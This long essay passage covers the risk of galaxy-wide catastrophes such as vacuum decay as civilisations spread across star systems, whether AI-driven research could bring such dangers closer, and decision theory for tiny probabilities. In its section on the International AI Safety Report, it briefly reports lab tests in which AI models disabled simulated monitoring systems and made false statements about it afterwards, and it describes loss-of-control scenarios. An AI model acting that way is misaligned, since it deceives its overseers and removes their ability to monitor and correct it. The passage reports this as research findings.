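The more familiar view is that spreading to other planets makes humanity safer. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* quotes Elon Musk and a former head of NASA, Michael Griffin, who both see settling other worlds as a way to protect humanity. It also reports Stephen Hawking's guess that we could face extinction if we don't do it within 100 years. They reason that other planets act as backups. If each of two planets has a 10% chance of dying out in a given century, from unrelated causes, the chance that both do is only 1%, and each extra planet cuts the risk by a factor of ten. But a planet is only a backup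 if it can survive alone. *Security Among The Stars* points out that a settlement that isn't self-sustaining may die even if the disaster never reaches it.

Torres rejected the familiar view in an essay inspired by the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies*. As Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2018) reports, Torres concluded that spreading through space could make humanity's annihilation more likely, because people on different worlds would develop their own cultures, languages and governments. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) discusses the same worry and whether space exploration would also greatly increase suffering. Hobbes thought that people without a ruler would live in constant fear of attack. No ruler could keep the peace between worlds that need years to exchange a message.

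But distance also protects people. *Space Settlement and the Time of Perils* argues that some groups would leave Earth to get away from everyone else, and would work hard to prevent contact. Computer viruses and designer diseases need contact to spread, so these groups might well escape them. The essay allows that vacuum decay could be an exception.

In June 2025, Toby Ord made a different argument that doesn't require anyone to be hostile, in a comment under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. If people settled 100 billion star systems, he wrote, the galaxy would face 100 billion centuries' worth of accident risk every century, at least from dangers that nobody can defend against. He considered this more robust than arguments about space wars, and that seems right, since even peaceful and well-run settlements have accidents.

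Ord also showed how the two effects of settling space could combine. Suppose every planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one in a million chance of destroying everyone. Suppose too that the survivors can always resettle a dead planet. With n planets, the risk to the whole civilisation in each century is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000.

The risk is about 10% with one planet and about 1% with two. It is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million, and then rises, reaching 63% with a million planets.

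These numbers are arbitrary, but they show that both sides could be right about different stages of settlement. In Ord's example, a civilisation would have to spread to about 105,000 planets before it faced as much danger as it had on one, and settling Mars would leave humanity far below that number.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that one star system starts an unstoppable catastrophe in one century. Let N be the number of system-centuries, which is the number of systems multiplied by the number of centuries. The chance that every system avoids disaster throughout is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

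1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) and there are 10¹¹ systems, the chance of ruin is about 9.5% in the first century and more than 99.99% over a hundred centuries. Such a civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average. To keep the risk for the whole galaxy down to 1% a century, each system would have to reduce its own risk to one in ten trillion.

In a 2025 talk in London, Ord explained why such a distant forecast can be easier than a nearer one. We can be sure that a light bulb will have failed after a thousand years of use, even if we can't say whether it will fail this month. A graph that Stone adapted from the talk for his essay shows the chance of an event rising towards 100% over time, and rising faster when more people can cause it.

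As Stone concludes, any chance above zero would eventually become a near-certainty if a civilisation had unlimited time. But new stars will probably stop forming after about 100 trillion years, and by then 10¹¹ systems would have accumulated 10²³ system-centuries. If p were 10⁻²⁴, the chance of ruin over that period would be less than 10%. Nobody has measured p for any of these dangers, and 10⁻¹² is only an illustration. Still, it is hard to imagine people behaving so reliably that only one system in 10²⁴ makes a fatal mistake in a century. A p that small would probably mean that the laws of physics, or some very dependable machinery, made the disaster almost impossible to cause.

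### The danger may not be real

The formula assumes that the catastrophe is possible. If there is only a credence q that it is, the chance of ruin becomes

q × [1 − (1 − p)^N],

which can never exceed q. For vacuum decay, *Destroying the universe* puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it at 25%. With that value and p = 10⁻¹², the risk is 2.4% in the first century and levels off just below 25%. No number of settlements can raise it further, because all of them live under the same laws of physics. If those laws rule out the disaster, a trillion careless civilisations are as safe as one.

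Stone states that his near-certainty assumes the dangers are real, but he omits this condition when he concludes that a catastrophe "will inevitably occur". He later put the chance that they are real at 20% to 70%, which implies that the overall chance of ruin is no higher than that. In a comment, Stone explained that by "probably" in his essay's title he meant just over 50%. Another commenter replied that this could still mean either that more than half of all large civilisations destroy themselves or that there is a better than even chance that almost all of them do. Only the second reading fits a danger that depends on a single unknown fact about physics.

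q therefore deserves the most attention. Stone had put it at 50% for vacuum decay because he accepted some surveyed physicists' view that advanced technology can do anything the laws of physics permit. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that physicists can predict exactly how a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms would behave, but nobody could make one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

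Uncertainty about p has a similar effect. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰. After 10,000 years, ruin is almost certain with the first value and very unlikely with the second, so averaging the two results gives an overall chance of about 50%. Averaging the two values of p before applying the formula would wrongly give 99.3%.

Ord's talk was about forecasts that get easier with time, but q doesn't get easier to estimate. Over a long enough period, someone will almost certainly cause the disaster if it is possible. Whether it is possible is as hard to answer for the year one million as for next century.

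A civilisation that survived could lower its estimate of q. One commenter compared this to tossing a coin that may have heads on both sides, where each head makes it more likely that the coin has no tails. Suppose a civilisation spread across 10¹¹ systems started with q at 25% and estimated that p would be 10⁻¹² if the danger were real. Its estimate of q would fall to about 11% after 1,000 safe years and to 0.2% after 5,000. Some philosophers wouldn't count survival as evidence in this way, which is the same disagreement as the one between Thomas and the defenders of the anthropic shadow.

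Stone answered, correctly, that a coin with two heads is very hard to tell from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. If p might be much smaller than 10⁻¹², we can conclude from 5,000 safe years only that it is probably below about 6 × 10⁻¹³. A risk of that size would still produce hundreds of disasters over the next million years.

### Do the systems act independently?

The formula also assumes that each system's chance of causing a disaster is independent of the others. If groups of a million systems always made the same choices, there would be only 100,000 independent chances of disaster per century, and the risk per century would fall from 9.5% to one in ten million. If the same AI program ran every system, the chance that any of them caused a disaster would be close to either zero or one, Stone notes, but this is reassuring only if somebody has checked the program.

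The risk of accidents may depend on the number of different experiments people try, which should rise much more slowly than the number of systems. If the laws of physics fully determine the result, a machine that runs safely in one system will be safe everywhere, and a billion copies add no risk. This argument doesn't work if each run has its own small chance of disaster, as it would if the machine relied on a rare quantum event. It also doesn't apply to deliberate destruction. Once somebody has worked out how to start vacuum decay, every system with the right equipment becomes a new source of risk.

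Ord doubted that a larger population within one system would raise the risk in proportion, because a well-governed system is safer than its most irresponsible citizen. The same might be true of neighbouring systems that watched one another, but it is harder to imagine for a whole galaxy. A signal takes roughly 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so people at one edge could build and use a dangerous machine long before anyone at the other edge knew about it.

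Some systems would also be more dangerous than others. Even if all but one system in a million posed no risk, and each of the exceptions had a one in a million chance of causing a disaster each century, the risk to the galaxy would still be about 9.5% a century.

### If the rate falls, or values converge

Ruin is certain in the long run only if the danger persists. Ord wrote that, to have a chance of surviving indefinitely, a civilisation would have to reduce its risk by some constant fraction every century. Let h be the expected number of disasters in the first century, and let d be the fraction by which that number falls each century afterwards. The expected total over all time is then h/d, and the chance of never having a disaster is about

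e^(−h/d).

In the galaxy above, h is 0.1. If the rate halved every century, the civilisation would have an 82% chance of lasting for ever. With a 10% fall each century, its chance would be 37%, and with a 1% fall it would be practically zero.

A slower decline might be enough for a civilisation with more modest ambitions. If the rate were half its original level in the second century, a third in the third and so on, the expected total would grow without limit, but extremely slowly. The civilisation would still have a 19% chance of surviving for a billion years. But if the rate stopped falling at some level above zero, ruin would again become almost certain, given enough time.

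Shared values might solve the problem without better engineering, and Stone considers this one of the best reasons to be less alarmed. If there are moral truths that advanced civilisations tend to discover, or if similar AI systems guide all of them, they may come to agree that nobody should risk destroying everything, even if they still disagree about everything else.

The agreement would have to be nearly universal. If p = 10⁻¹² for each system that didn't share it and zero for the rest, a galaxy could contain only about 10,000 exceptions, or one system in ten million, and still have a 90% chance of lasting a billion years. Accidents could happen even among people who agreed. Civilisations might also converge on the opposite view. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galaxy is to end suffering on an enormous scale, and if moral reflection led everyone to that conclusion,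 agreement would make the outcome worse.

### What the speed of light leaves standing

Even an unstoppable disaster can't travel faster than light, but this hardly helps within a galaxy, because a vacuum bubble would cross the Milky Way in about 100,000 years. In a universe that wasn't expanding, a bubble would eventually catch even people who fled at great speed in opposite directions. As a commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* explained, two probes that each leave home at 70% of the speed of light separate at only 94% of it, measured from either probe.

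The universe's expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves here now can only reach galaxies within a certain distance, called the cosmological event horizon. The appendix to *Destroying the universe* uses this limit to model vacuum decay across many galaxies. In the model, settlers spread outwards from home at the speed of light, with some chance of triggering decay in each galaxy as soon as they arrive.

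Call the horizon distance 1, correcting for the way expansion stretches space. A bubble that starts at distance x from home can travel only a further 1 − x, because the settlers have already used up part of the available distance. It therefore destroys a given galaxy only if the distance from home to the trigger, plus the distance from the trigger to the galaxy, is no more than 1. The triggers that can do this lie inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, with home and the galaxy as its two foci. For a galaxy at distance r, this ellipsoid takes up (1 − r²)/8 of the whole region. If M is the expected number of triggers in the region, the galaxy survives with probability

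e^(−M(1 − r²)/8).

Near the frontier, where r is almost 1, the ellipsoid is very thin and few triggers fall inside it. Averaged over all the galaxies, the surviving share is about 12/M when M is large. The table compares this with the case where a single trigger anywhere destroys everything.

| Expected triggers (M) | Average share of galaxies that survive | Chance of survival if one trigger destroyed everything |
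|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 37% |
| 20 | 45% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 12% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

A trigger in a random place destroys only about 5% of the galaxies on average, because most of the region lies far from home and bubbles that start there have little time left to spread. A trigger at home would destroy all the galaxies except those at the very edge.

Real settlers would travel slower than light and would probably take a while to trigger anything. If the delay is T, and H is the rate at which the universe expands, the frontier stays ahead of the bubbles when the settlers' speed, as a fraction of the speed of light, is greater than

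e^(−HT).

The time 1/H is about 14 billion years. If the settlers of a galaxy took a billion years to trigger decay, expanding at 93% of the speed of light would be fast enough. If they took a million years, the expansion would have to average more than 99.99% of the speed of light, including any stops to build new ships. The surviving share still falls as a power of M when settlers are fast enough, but it falls exponentially when they are too slow, because the bubbles then catch the frontier as well. A civilisation that moved at half the speed of light would therefore lose almost everything if there were many triggers.

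The model also gives each galaxy a single chance to trigger decay. This conflicts with the accumulation argument, in which the danger returns every century. A galaxy at the frontier may be safe from its neighbours, but if it runs a constant risk of triggering decay itself, it will eventually do so. So the power law can describe lasting survival only if galaxies become safe after surviving some dangerous period.

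The same problem limits the protection from cosmic expansion. According to a commenter in the same thread, expansion will cut off our Local Group of galaxies from everything outside in 100 to 150 billion years, after which nothing elsewhere could harm it. But at the risk in the earlier example, a civilisation would last only about 1,000 years, so the separation would come much too late. Even if a million separate groups existed from the start, each facing that risk, the last one would survive for only about 14,000 years on average.

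### Aliens and the age of the universe

Stone concludes that "If aliens exist, there is no long-term future". Their star systems would add to N, and nothing humans did could reduce that part of the risk. A bubble they had started might already be on its way, and we would have almost no warning. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced aliens we meet will probably be artificial intelligences and a threat to our existence. One of the arguments draws on the Dark Forest Hypothesis, the idea that civilisations hide, and attack any others they find, because they can't trust one another. Stone's argument applies even if the aliens are friendly, as long as they sometimes make mistakes.

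But aliens can't cause a disaster that is physically impossible. If q is 25%, the chance that their vacuum bubbles will destroy us is at most 25%, however many aliens there are. A bubble that starts beyond our cosmic event horizon will also never reach us, so only aliens within it could destroy us this way.

One reader of Stone's essay objected that we are still here. The universe is 13.8 billion years old. If planets typically need about 4.5 billion years to produce a civilisation, as the Earth did, other civilisations could have arisen up to nine billion years before ours. The reader assumed that a civilisation could settle a galaxy in 100 million years. So either we are alone in this part of the universe, or the dangers are exaggerated, or somebody benign is keeping the peace.

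Stone replied that this could be an observation selection effect, and that our survival may mean only that no aliens arose near enough to kill us. The reader answered that aliens might still exist nearby without causing disasters. Physicists and philosophers have had the same dispute about whether our survival is evidence about natural vacuum decay. If survival does count as evidence, as Thomas argues, it limits how many alien-made bubbles we should have expected to reach us by now. If we should have expected more than three, we had less than a 5% chance of still being here. But that number depends both on how many old civilisations there are and on how often each one causes a disaster, so we can't tell from our survival whether aliens are rare or just rarely cause disasters.

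Stone's conclusion would look different if astronomers found many civilisations that had each occupied a galaxy for a billion years. Those civilisations would have tested the vulnerable universe hypothesis many times without destroying themselves or us. On Thomas's view of survival, this would be good evidence that unstoppable disasters are impossible, or that advanced civilisations know how to avoid them. If we are alone, nobody has tested the hypothesis yet, and the long survival of the universe is very little evidence of what our descendants might do.

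## Could advanced AI bring these dangers closer?

If AI systems take over research, a civilisation could become able to build machines that might wreck a galaxy much sooner than it would with human researchers. Such machines are so far beyond present engineering that most people would put them thousands of years away, but that guess assumes humans will keep making discoveries at roughly today's pace.

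### How centuries of research might fit into years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this pace by imagining the last century happening ten times as fast. The United States would have dropped its first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

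They use a standard economic model to estimate how much research this would take:

g = α S^0.75 A^(−2.4),

where g is the yearly growth of technology, A is its present level, S is the total research effort and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work, and the power of −2.4 for the fact that people find the easiest ideas first. To make technology grow ten times faster, research effort would have to jump about 21-fold at once. It would then have to grow by 40% a year as ideas got harder to find, compared with about 4% a year over the last century. After ten years, effort would be about 620 times its original level.

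AI might supply that many researchers, even though humanity can't. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least ten-billion-fold, and perhaps a hundred-trillion-fold, in the decade after AI matches human researchers. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which is one-millionth of their lowest forecast.

The same model also implies a limit to this acceleration. Each extra century of progress requires research effort to grow about 50-fold, so even a hundred-trillion-fold increase would produce at most about 800 years of progress. Ten thousand years of progress would require a 10¹⁷⁰-fold increase, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. AI could therefore bring a danger much closer if the danger is a few centuries away at today's pace, but probably not if it is ten thousand years away.

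This conclusion depends on a formula that economists fitted to less than a century of data. Years of average progress are also a poor guide to when a particular invention will arrive. The first atomic bombs exploded only twelve years after Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make the narrower claim that automating AI research and development could compress years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. Companies can run many copies of an AI system at once, so automating this work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers,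 and these systems would then help build better successors. According to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026), Chan and colleagues accept that hardware limits, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent this process.

AI researchers in general are divided on whether technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years if AI did nearly all research. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument for this is broadly correct, the same as in 2016.

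### Has research begun to speed up?

AI already does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing their own code to using coding agents that write and edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic's model, Claude, now writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before its coding tool came out, and that each person produces eight times as much code. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so they warrant some caution.

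Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up. This is consistent with the other figures. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90% to make it ten times faster. Because most of the speed-up would come as AI took over the last part of the work, the lack of a twofold speed-up now is weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

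Writing more code is also different from making discoveries. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. So far, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time to one thirty-third of the original. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that people worked about 16 hours for each 1% gain, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

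To find out when AI progress would start to feed itself, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study what happens when training methods become 1% more efficient. This affects the rate of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which can help find it. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computers if

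a + bc > 1.

Here a is the direct percentage change in the rate of improvement, c is the percentage gain in AI capability, and b is the percentage change in that rate for each 1% gain in capability. If the total is below 1, progress slows unless somebody keeps adding people or computers.

Cunningham and colleagues then apply this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the overall ability of AI models. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to become self-reinforcing. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it seems to be rising. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call these calculations "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% estimate also depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so a fairly ordinary error could close the gap with the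 15% threshold or widen it.

Even if AI did speed up its own progress, it might improve mainly at the tasks involved in improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from broader ones that would affect the rest of the economy. An AI that became very good at training other AIs would bring vacuum decay closer only if it or its successors were also much better at physics.

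Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit based on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If the first generation took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. But if training and testing always took at least a month, there could be at most twelve generations a year. Ord shows that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. Even if it doesn't, growth could still be faster than exponential.

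Forecast dates move easily, and they have continued to shift. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### The case for slower change

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also criticise numerical estimates of extinction risk from AI, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society more slowly. Companies have to turn better AI methods into useful products, and people then have to change how they work to benefit from them. These steps can take decades, however fast the methods improve. They compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and working practices around it.

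They also argue that AI has to learn many tasks from experience in the real world, where mistakes can do serious damage. A developer of self-driving cars, for example, can't collect that experience too quickly without endangering people. More research also doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress, since researchers often concentrate on popular ideas and neglect others. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades.

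AI has spread faster in some fields than in others. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), medical AI often needs three to five more years to reach widespread use after matching doctors in research settings, because of regulatory approval, training and changes to clinics. But coding assistants became common among software developers within one to four years of release. Since AI companies write a lot of software, AI research may be one of the fields where the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest.

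Their argument is also weaker for catastrophes than for economic growth. A new technology has to reach millions of workplaces to transform an economy, but a single laboratory could start vacuum decay. But that laboratory might need a machine larger than a planet, which only a vast industry could build. The slow spread of technology would therefore delay giant accelerators much more than it would delay a malicious computer program.

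### What faster thinking cannot shorten

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because researchers can make progress in them by reasoning and simulation. They expect a smaller speedup in high-energy particle physics, where experiments are slow and expensive.

An accelerator that reached the Planck energy using existing methods would be on the scale of a galaxy, and its builders, however intelligent, would need more than ten thousand years just to travel from one end to the other.

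Distance rules out the crude version of the machine for thousands of years, but with more thinking they might work out how to build the much shorter version, which uses the strongest possible electric fields and which light could cross in half a minute.

Building would still take time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that once robots could build factories and more robots, industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. An industry that began with a million tonnes of machinery and doubled every year would have as much mass as the Moon after about 46 years, if it could find the materials and get rid of its waste heat. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fusion plants on Earth producing half as much power as the planet receives from the Sun would warm it by tens of degrees, so an industry using that much power would have to move into space.

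Energy looks like less of an obstacle. Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would provide over a billion times as much energy as humanity uses today. With an industry on that scale and a workable design, a machine the size of the solar system might be only decades away.

AI could not bring forward the risk from billions of independent star systems in the same way. Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach the ten nearest star systems in around a decade, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse. But crossing the Milky Way would take about 100,000 years, so the accumulated risk from 100 billion systems would lie in the distant future even if the first ships left this century.

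### Could AI settle whether the dangers are real?

Faster theoretical research could also help people assess these dangers. In *Import AI 480*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an AI company that proved a conjecture about quantum physics. AI might also settle the open vacuum decay calculations about small black holes and the wave of Higgs bosons.

In the fault tree for vacuum decay, the estimate would fall from 25% to 16%, all of it from the quantum-gravity channel, if calculations ruled out both of those methods. It would rise to about 75% if they showed that a civilisation could make the wave. But better calculations would still not test the Standard Model at the relevant energies.

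People would also need a way to check the results. A computer can verify every step of a formal proof, but not whether the proof's assumptions describe the real universe. A thousand copies of one AI model also wouldn't count as a thousand independent reviewers, since they could all make the same mistake.

A calculation that establishes whether a danger is real may also show how to cause it. Strumia's electron-beam scheme, prepared with help from AI, is useful for assessing the risk because it gives physicists something specific to test. If the scheme holds up, it will also be the beginning of a design.

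### How the International AI Safety Report treats speculative outcomes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment of AI risk, leaves these questions out. Over 100 experts contributed to it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. It covers only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable ones. It omits subjects such as copyright and bias, which the previous edition included, and uses evidence published before December 2025. Its risk chapters cover misuse, malfunctions and effects on society, but not physics disasters or other star systems. This reflects the report's chosen scope and is not evidence that such dangers are unlikely.

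Bengio and colleagues are cautious about acceleration too. They consider four scenarios for 2030 plausible, ranging from stalled progress to AI that matches or surpasses people at mental work. In a pilot study they cite, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that the next few years would compress six years of AI progress into two, and superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues say there is very little evidence about what happens when AI automates its own research. Some of their evidence is already out of date. They reported that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but by September 2026 OpenAI said its systems routinely did research tasks that would take its staff days. The two claims use different tests, so comparing them doesn't show how fast AI has progressed.

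The closest scenario to hostile superintelligence that Bengio and colleagues consider is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others find it implausible. Bengio and colleagues ask whether AI systems could develop the necessary abilities, whether the systems would tend to use them harmfully, and whether people would give them the opportunity, but they don't estimate a probability. They also look for early signs, such as laboratory tests in which AI models have disabled simulated monitoring systems and made false statements about it afterwards. They conclude that current systems can't cause a loss of control, but that the relevant abilities are improving.

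This method works for speculative dangers that give some warning. Engineers would probably build self-copying factories long before anyone launched a self-replicating probe, so people could watch for the factories. Vacuum decay has no smaller version to watch for, but people could watch for machines powerful enough to cause it.

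## Should such uncertain guesses change what people do now?

Nobody yet knows whether vacuum decay is possible, how likely anyone is to cause it, or how many similar dangers remain undiscovered. Some philosophers think people should act on such dangers anyway, because even a tiny chance of losing an enormous future matters a great deal. Others think this reasoning could justify almost anything.

### Multiplying tiny chances by vast losses

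The case for acting relies on expected value. Bostrom once estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² happy lives. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives this figure only a 0.01% chance of being right, which still leaves 10⁴⁸ expected lives. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ would then save 10²⁸ lives on average, over a billion billion times the number of people alive today.

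Bostrom himself showed in 2009 how this kind of multiplication can go wrong. In his story, "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal thinks there is even one chance in a quadrillion that the mugger will keep his promise, handing over the wallet gains him 1,000 happy days on average. If Pascal is more sceptical than that, the mugger can offer more days.

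One reply is that promises become less believable as they get bigger. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that this reply works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and that anyone who slightly doubts this rule still faces the original problem.

A better reply is that Pascal has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this sort of argument "the naming game", because people can always name another enormous possibility. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, which he would readily give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

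Fears of unspecified dangers give people little reason to choose one action over another, because they cancel out. If one person fears that settling other star systems will provoke some unimaginable catastrophe, another can fear the same of staying on Earth. Vacuum decay is different because it has a stated mechanism, which gives people a reason to think that some actions are more dangerous than others.

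### Fanaticism and its alternatives

Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however small, and any guaranteed benefit v, there is some value V so large that a chance ε of getting V is better than v for certain. He illustrates it with a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, and spending it on research that might one day allow infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the research has only one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of working, its expected value is higher.

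Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were equally likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was one in 100 or one in a million. But people who misjudge a 1% chance could still be right to ignore a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

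The alternatives to fanaticism have problems too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

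In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who takes every swap and is happy with the result is reckless. Someone who stops along the way is timid, because they give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other choice is to approve of every swap but still prefer the first ticket to the last, which breaks the rule that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has one of these three faults.

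The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel responds in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that people can stop using formal decision theory when it gives bad results, since they managed without it for most of history. That seems reasonable for someone facing the devil, but a government deciding whether to pay for safety research would need another way to choose.

A common form of timidity is to ignore any probability below a threshold. Thorstad lists proposed thresholds from about 10⁻⁵ (Condorcet) and 10⁻⁶ (Borel) down to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ (the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton). Another form is to put a ceiling on value, so each extra happy life counts for less when there have already been many. Wilkinson objects that whether to fund a risky project could then depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt, although nobody can affect them now.

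The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill answer that work on the distant future may not require fanaticism, which means letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide what to do. Cyclists sensibly wear helmets even though their risk of dying is only about one in a million over 35 miles. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that spending a billion dollars well has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI.

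Galactic dangers are a harder case. A 25% credence that somebody could trigger vacuum decay is far above any of these thresholds, but the chance that an action today would prevent it is much smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10% chance of settling the stars, and that a rule agreed this century has a one in 10,000 chance of still governing the settlers and, if it does, a 10% chance of stopping a disaster. Multiplying these by the 25% gives a one in four million chance that the rule prevents a disaster. Borel would ignore a chance that small, but Monton would not.

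The expected value of the future may not exist. In *The unexpected value of the future*, Wilkinson compares the future to a gamble whose possible gains and losses are so extreme that they have no defined average. He proposes an extension of expected value theory to handle this, but anyone who relies on simply multiplying probabilities by values also has to defend such an extension.

### Can anyone tell which actions help?

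In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and she turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argued that ordinary acts also affect who is born for the rest of history, and that we have no idea whether the total effect is good or bad.

Greaves argued in 2016 that not knowing an act's distant effects is often harmless. Helping somebody across a road might hold up traffic and change which children people conceive, but the unforeseen effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel in expectation. She was more worried about cases with serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Research on vacuum decay is an example, since a published calculation might help people avoid the disaster or help somebody cause it.

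For these harder cases, Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that people who think they may be clueless usually also give some credence to the view that, say, nuclear war is more likely to harm the distant future than to improve it. Cluelessness gives them no reason to act either way, so they should act on the other view. A commenter under the essay objected that this doesn't work for people whose beliefs are too vague to yield a single expected value. For example, if you can't rank two careers, an extra £10 a year in one of them won't settle the choice.

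Chappell's reply is more persuasive about nuclear war than about laws for galactic settlers. Hardly anyone thinks a nuclear war would improve the distant future, but people can reasonably disagree about whether such laws would prevent disasters or create a tyranny.

Christian Tarsney studied a related problem, which is that later events may cancel whatever difference we make. A civilisation that we save this century might perish in the next. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the chance that our influence survives for t years is e^(−rt). In one version of his model, settlers spread in every direction at a steady speed, so the value at stake grows roughly as t³. The expected total is then proportional to

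∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴.

Halving r multiplies the total by 16. If someone is 99% sure that r is one in a thousand but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in a million, the second possibility contributes about ten billion times as much as the first. The real ratio would be smaller, because settlers would run out of nearby stars. Tarsney concluded that the case for focusing on the distant future looks strong if people simply maximise expected value, but that on some views of the world it depends on tiny chances of enormous gains. The best answer to the fading of our influence therefore raises the problem of fanaticism again.

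### What removing this century's risk is worth

It seems obvious that the more danger humanity faces, the more valuable it is to reduce the danger. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that this can be false. If each century that humanity survives is worth v, and each carries a risk r of extinction, the future is worth

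v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r, the risk per century, is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, where v is the value of one century. Removing all of this century's risk divides every term in the sum by 0.8 and raises the total to 5v, a gain of v. If r were 0.1%, the future would be worth 999v, but removing this century's risk would still gain only v.

Assuming that each century is worth more than the last raises the value of reducing risk, but mainly when risk is low. In *High risk, low reward*, the later published version of the argument, Thorstad considers value that grows with the cube of time. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 60v if the risk is 20% a century, and about 75 million v if it is 0.2%.

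People who think current risk is high can therefore most easily justify the claim that the stakes are astronomical by appealing to the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming risk is 20% a century until the perilous period ends.

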